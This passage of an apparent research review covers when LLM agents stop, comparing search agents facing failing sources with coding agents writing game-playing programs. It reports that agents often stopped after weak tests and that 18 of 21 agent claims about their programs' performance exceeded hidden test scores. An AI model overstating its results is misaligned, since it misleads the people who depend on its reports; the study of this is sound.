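Qwen3-32B had nearly the same success rate when the budget was stated as when the rule was enforced, but only the enforced rule made stopping depend on the useless results. The positive $\Delta$ under that rule is expected, because the software applies it. A repeat on 300 new questions gave similar results.

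An agent that responds to evidence can still have a negative $\Delta$, because finding something useful earlier may give it good reason to answer, which lowers $\Delta$. Zhang and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each additional useless judgment changed the chance of answering, controlling for earlier useful ones. With the basic prompt, the change was only −0.02 to −0.01 for the smaller models. In simulations with an eight-action budget, the test missed a rule of stopping after seven useless results, giving zero because the agent reached its deadline first.

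When the prompt stated the five-result rule, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it to some extent, but the other two models did not. The smaller models were also shown a running count of useless judgments, but they didn't use it to decide when to stop. A stated penalty of 0.05 points per call didn't make them stop either, but the models were never trained with that penalty, so a step penalty in a training reward could have a different effect.

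Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without help. Zhang and colleagues tested it on just 100 questions, using a version of $\Delta$ based on when the source had failed rather than the agent's judgments. The model still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

The evidence about outcome rewards comes from a single agent, Search-R1, which was trained to search with reinforcement learning. On a failing source, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until the end on 45%. At the same step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer series of failures. But Search-R1 also judged 89% of genuine results useless, so the version of $\Delta$ based on its judgments is hard to interpret. After five useless judgments in a row, it answered 18% of the time, more often than the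 smaller models. Outcome reward didn't teach this agent to stop on accumulated failures, but this is weak evidence about agents trained with sources that often fail or with a penalty for each search.

### Run lengths that nobody specified

Agents also settle into typical run lengths when they have no stated budget. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, asked coding agents to write programs that play games, including a dungeon game, StarCraft II and Civilization. The agents could test their programs as often as they liked and decided when to stop. Some sessions had an outside time limit that the agents didn't know about.

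In most sessions, the agent never saw a result showing that it had solved the task. The length of these sessions depended mainly on the model. The typical stopping point ranged from about 102,000 newly read tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For six of the seven models tested on several games, the median stopping point differed by at most 15% between games. Individual sessions varied much more, often by a factor of two or three.

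Agents usually didn't stop when their performance plateaued. In the dungeon game, the strongest models reached 90% of their final performance within the first 25% to 40% of a session, then kept working. Sessions ended earlier when the agent saw clear evidence of success, which meant clearing at least 95% of its own test games in the dungeon game or winning several full games in a row in StarCraft II. Even then, the agent usually spent some time polishing the program before stopping.

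Huang and Xiao describe this as a race in which a session ends at the model's typical length or after a solved result and some polishing, whichever comes first. For 7 of 10 models, this account predicted the stopping points of new sessions better than typical length alone. They devised it after seeing the data, although a separate analysis planned in advance supports it. They use typical length to describe the models' behavior and do not claim that the models contain an internal budget.

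Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's Civilization sessions ran for up to sixteen times the model's typical length. When a transcript becomes too long, the agent's software replaces older parts with a summary, which happened dozens of times in these sessions.

GPT-6 Astra was the exception. It ended 14 sessions itself, all after a solved result and none after a failed final test. It seemed to base its decision to stop on evidence, but it solved these tasks so quickly that the experiment couldn't show when it would give up on one it couldn't solve.

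For the other models, the last test before stopping was often weak evidence. In 65 of 91 dungeon-game sessions that agents ended themselves, the final round of tests used only games the agent had already tried. Of the 21 claims agents made about how well their final program would perform, 18 were higher than its score on hidden test games. An agent can therefore stop after a successful test and still overstate how well its program works.

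The two studies are compatible because they examine different evidence. Agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment rarely stopped when results showed that further searching was useless, while agents in Huang and Xiao's stopped sooner when results showed that the work had succeeded. An agent could do both, stopping sooner after success but continuing to some habitual or stated limit when nothing is working.

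Training budgets might explain why typical run lengths differ between models, since Shen and colleagues' agents learned different run lengths from different limits. Huang and Xiao didn't vary how the models were trained, so their data can't test this. Most Claude and GPT models also ran in their own vendors' agent programs, which may explain some of the difference between the two families. A direct test would train copies of one model under different budgets, then give them the same unsolved tasks in the same program with no stated limit. If the copies stopped at different lengths after seeing equally poor results, the training budget would be the likely cause.
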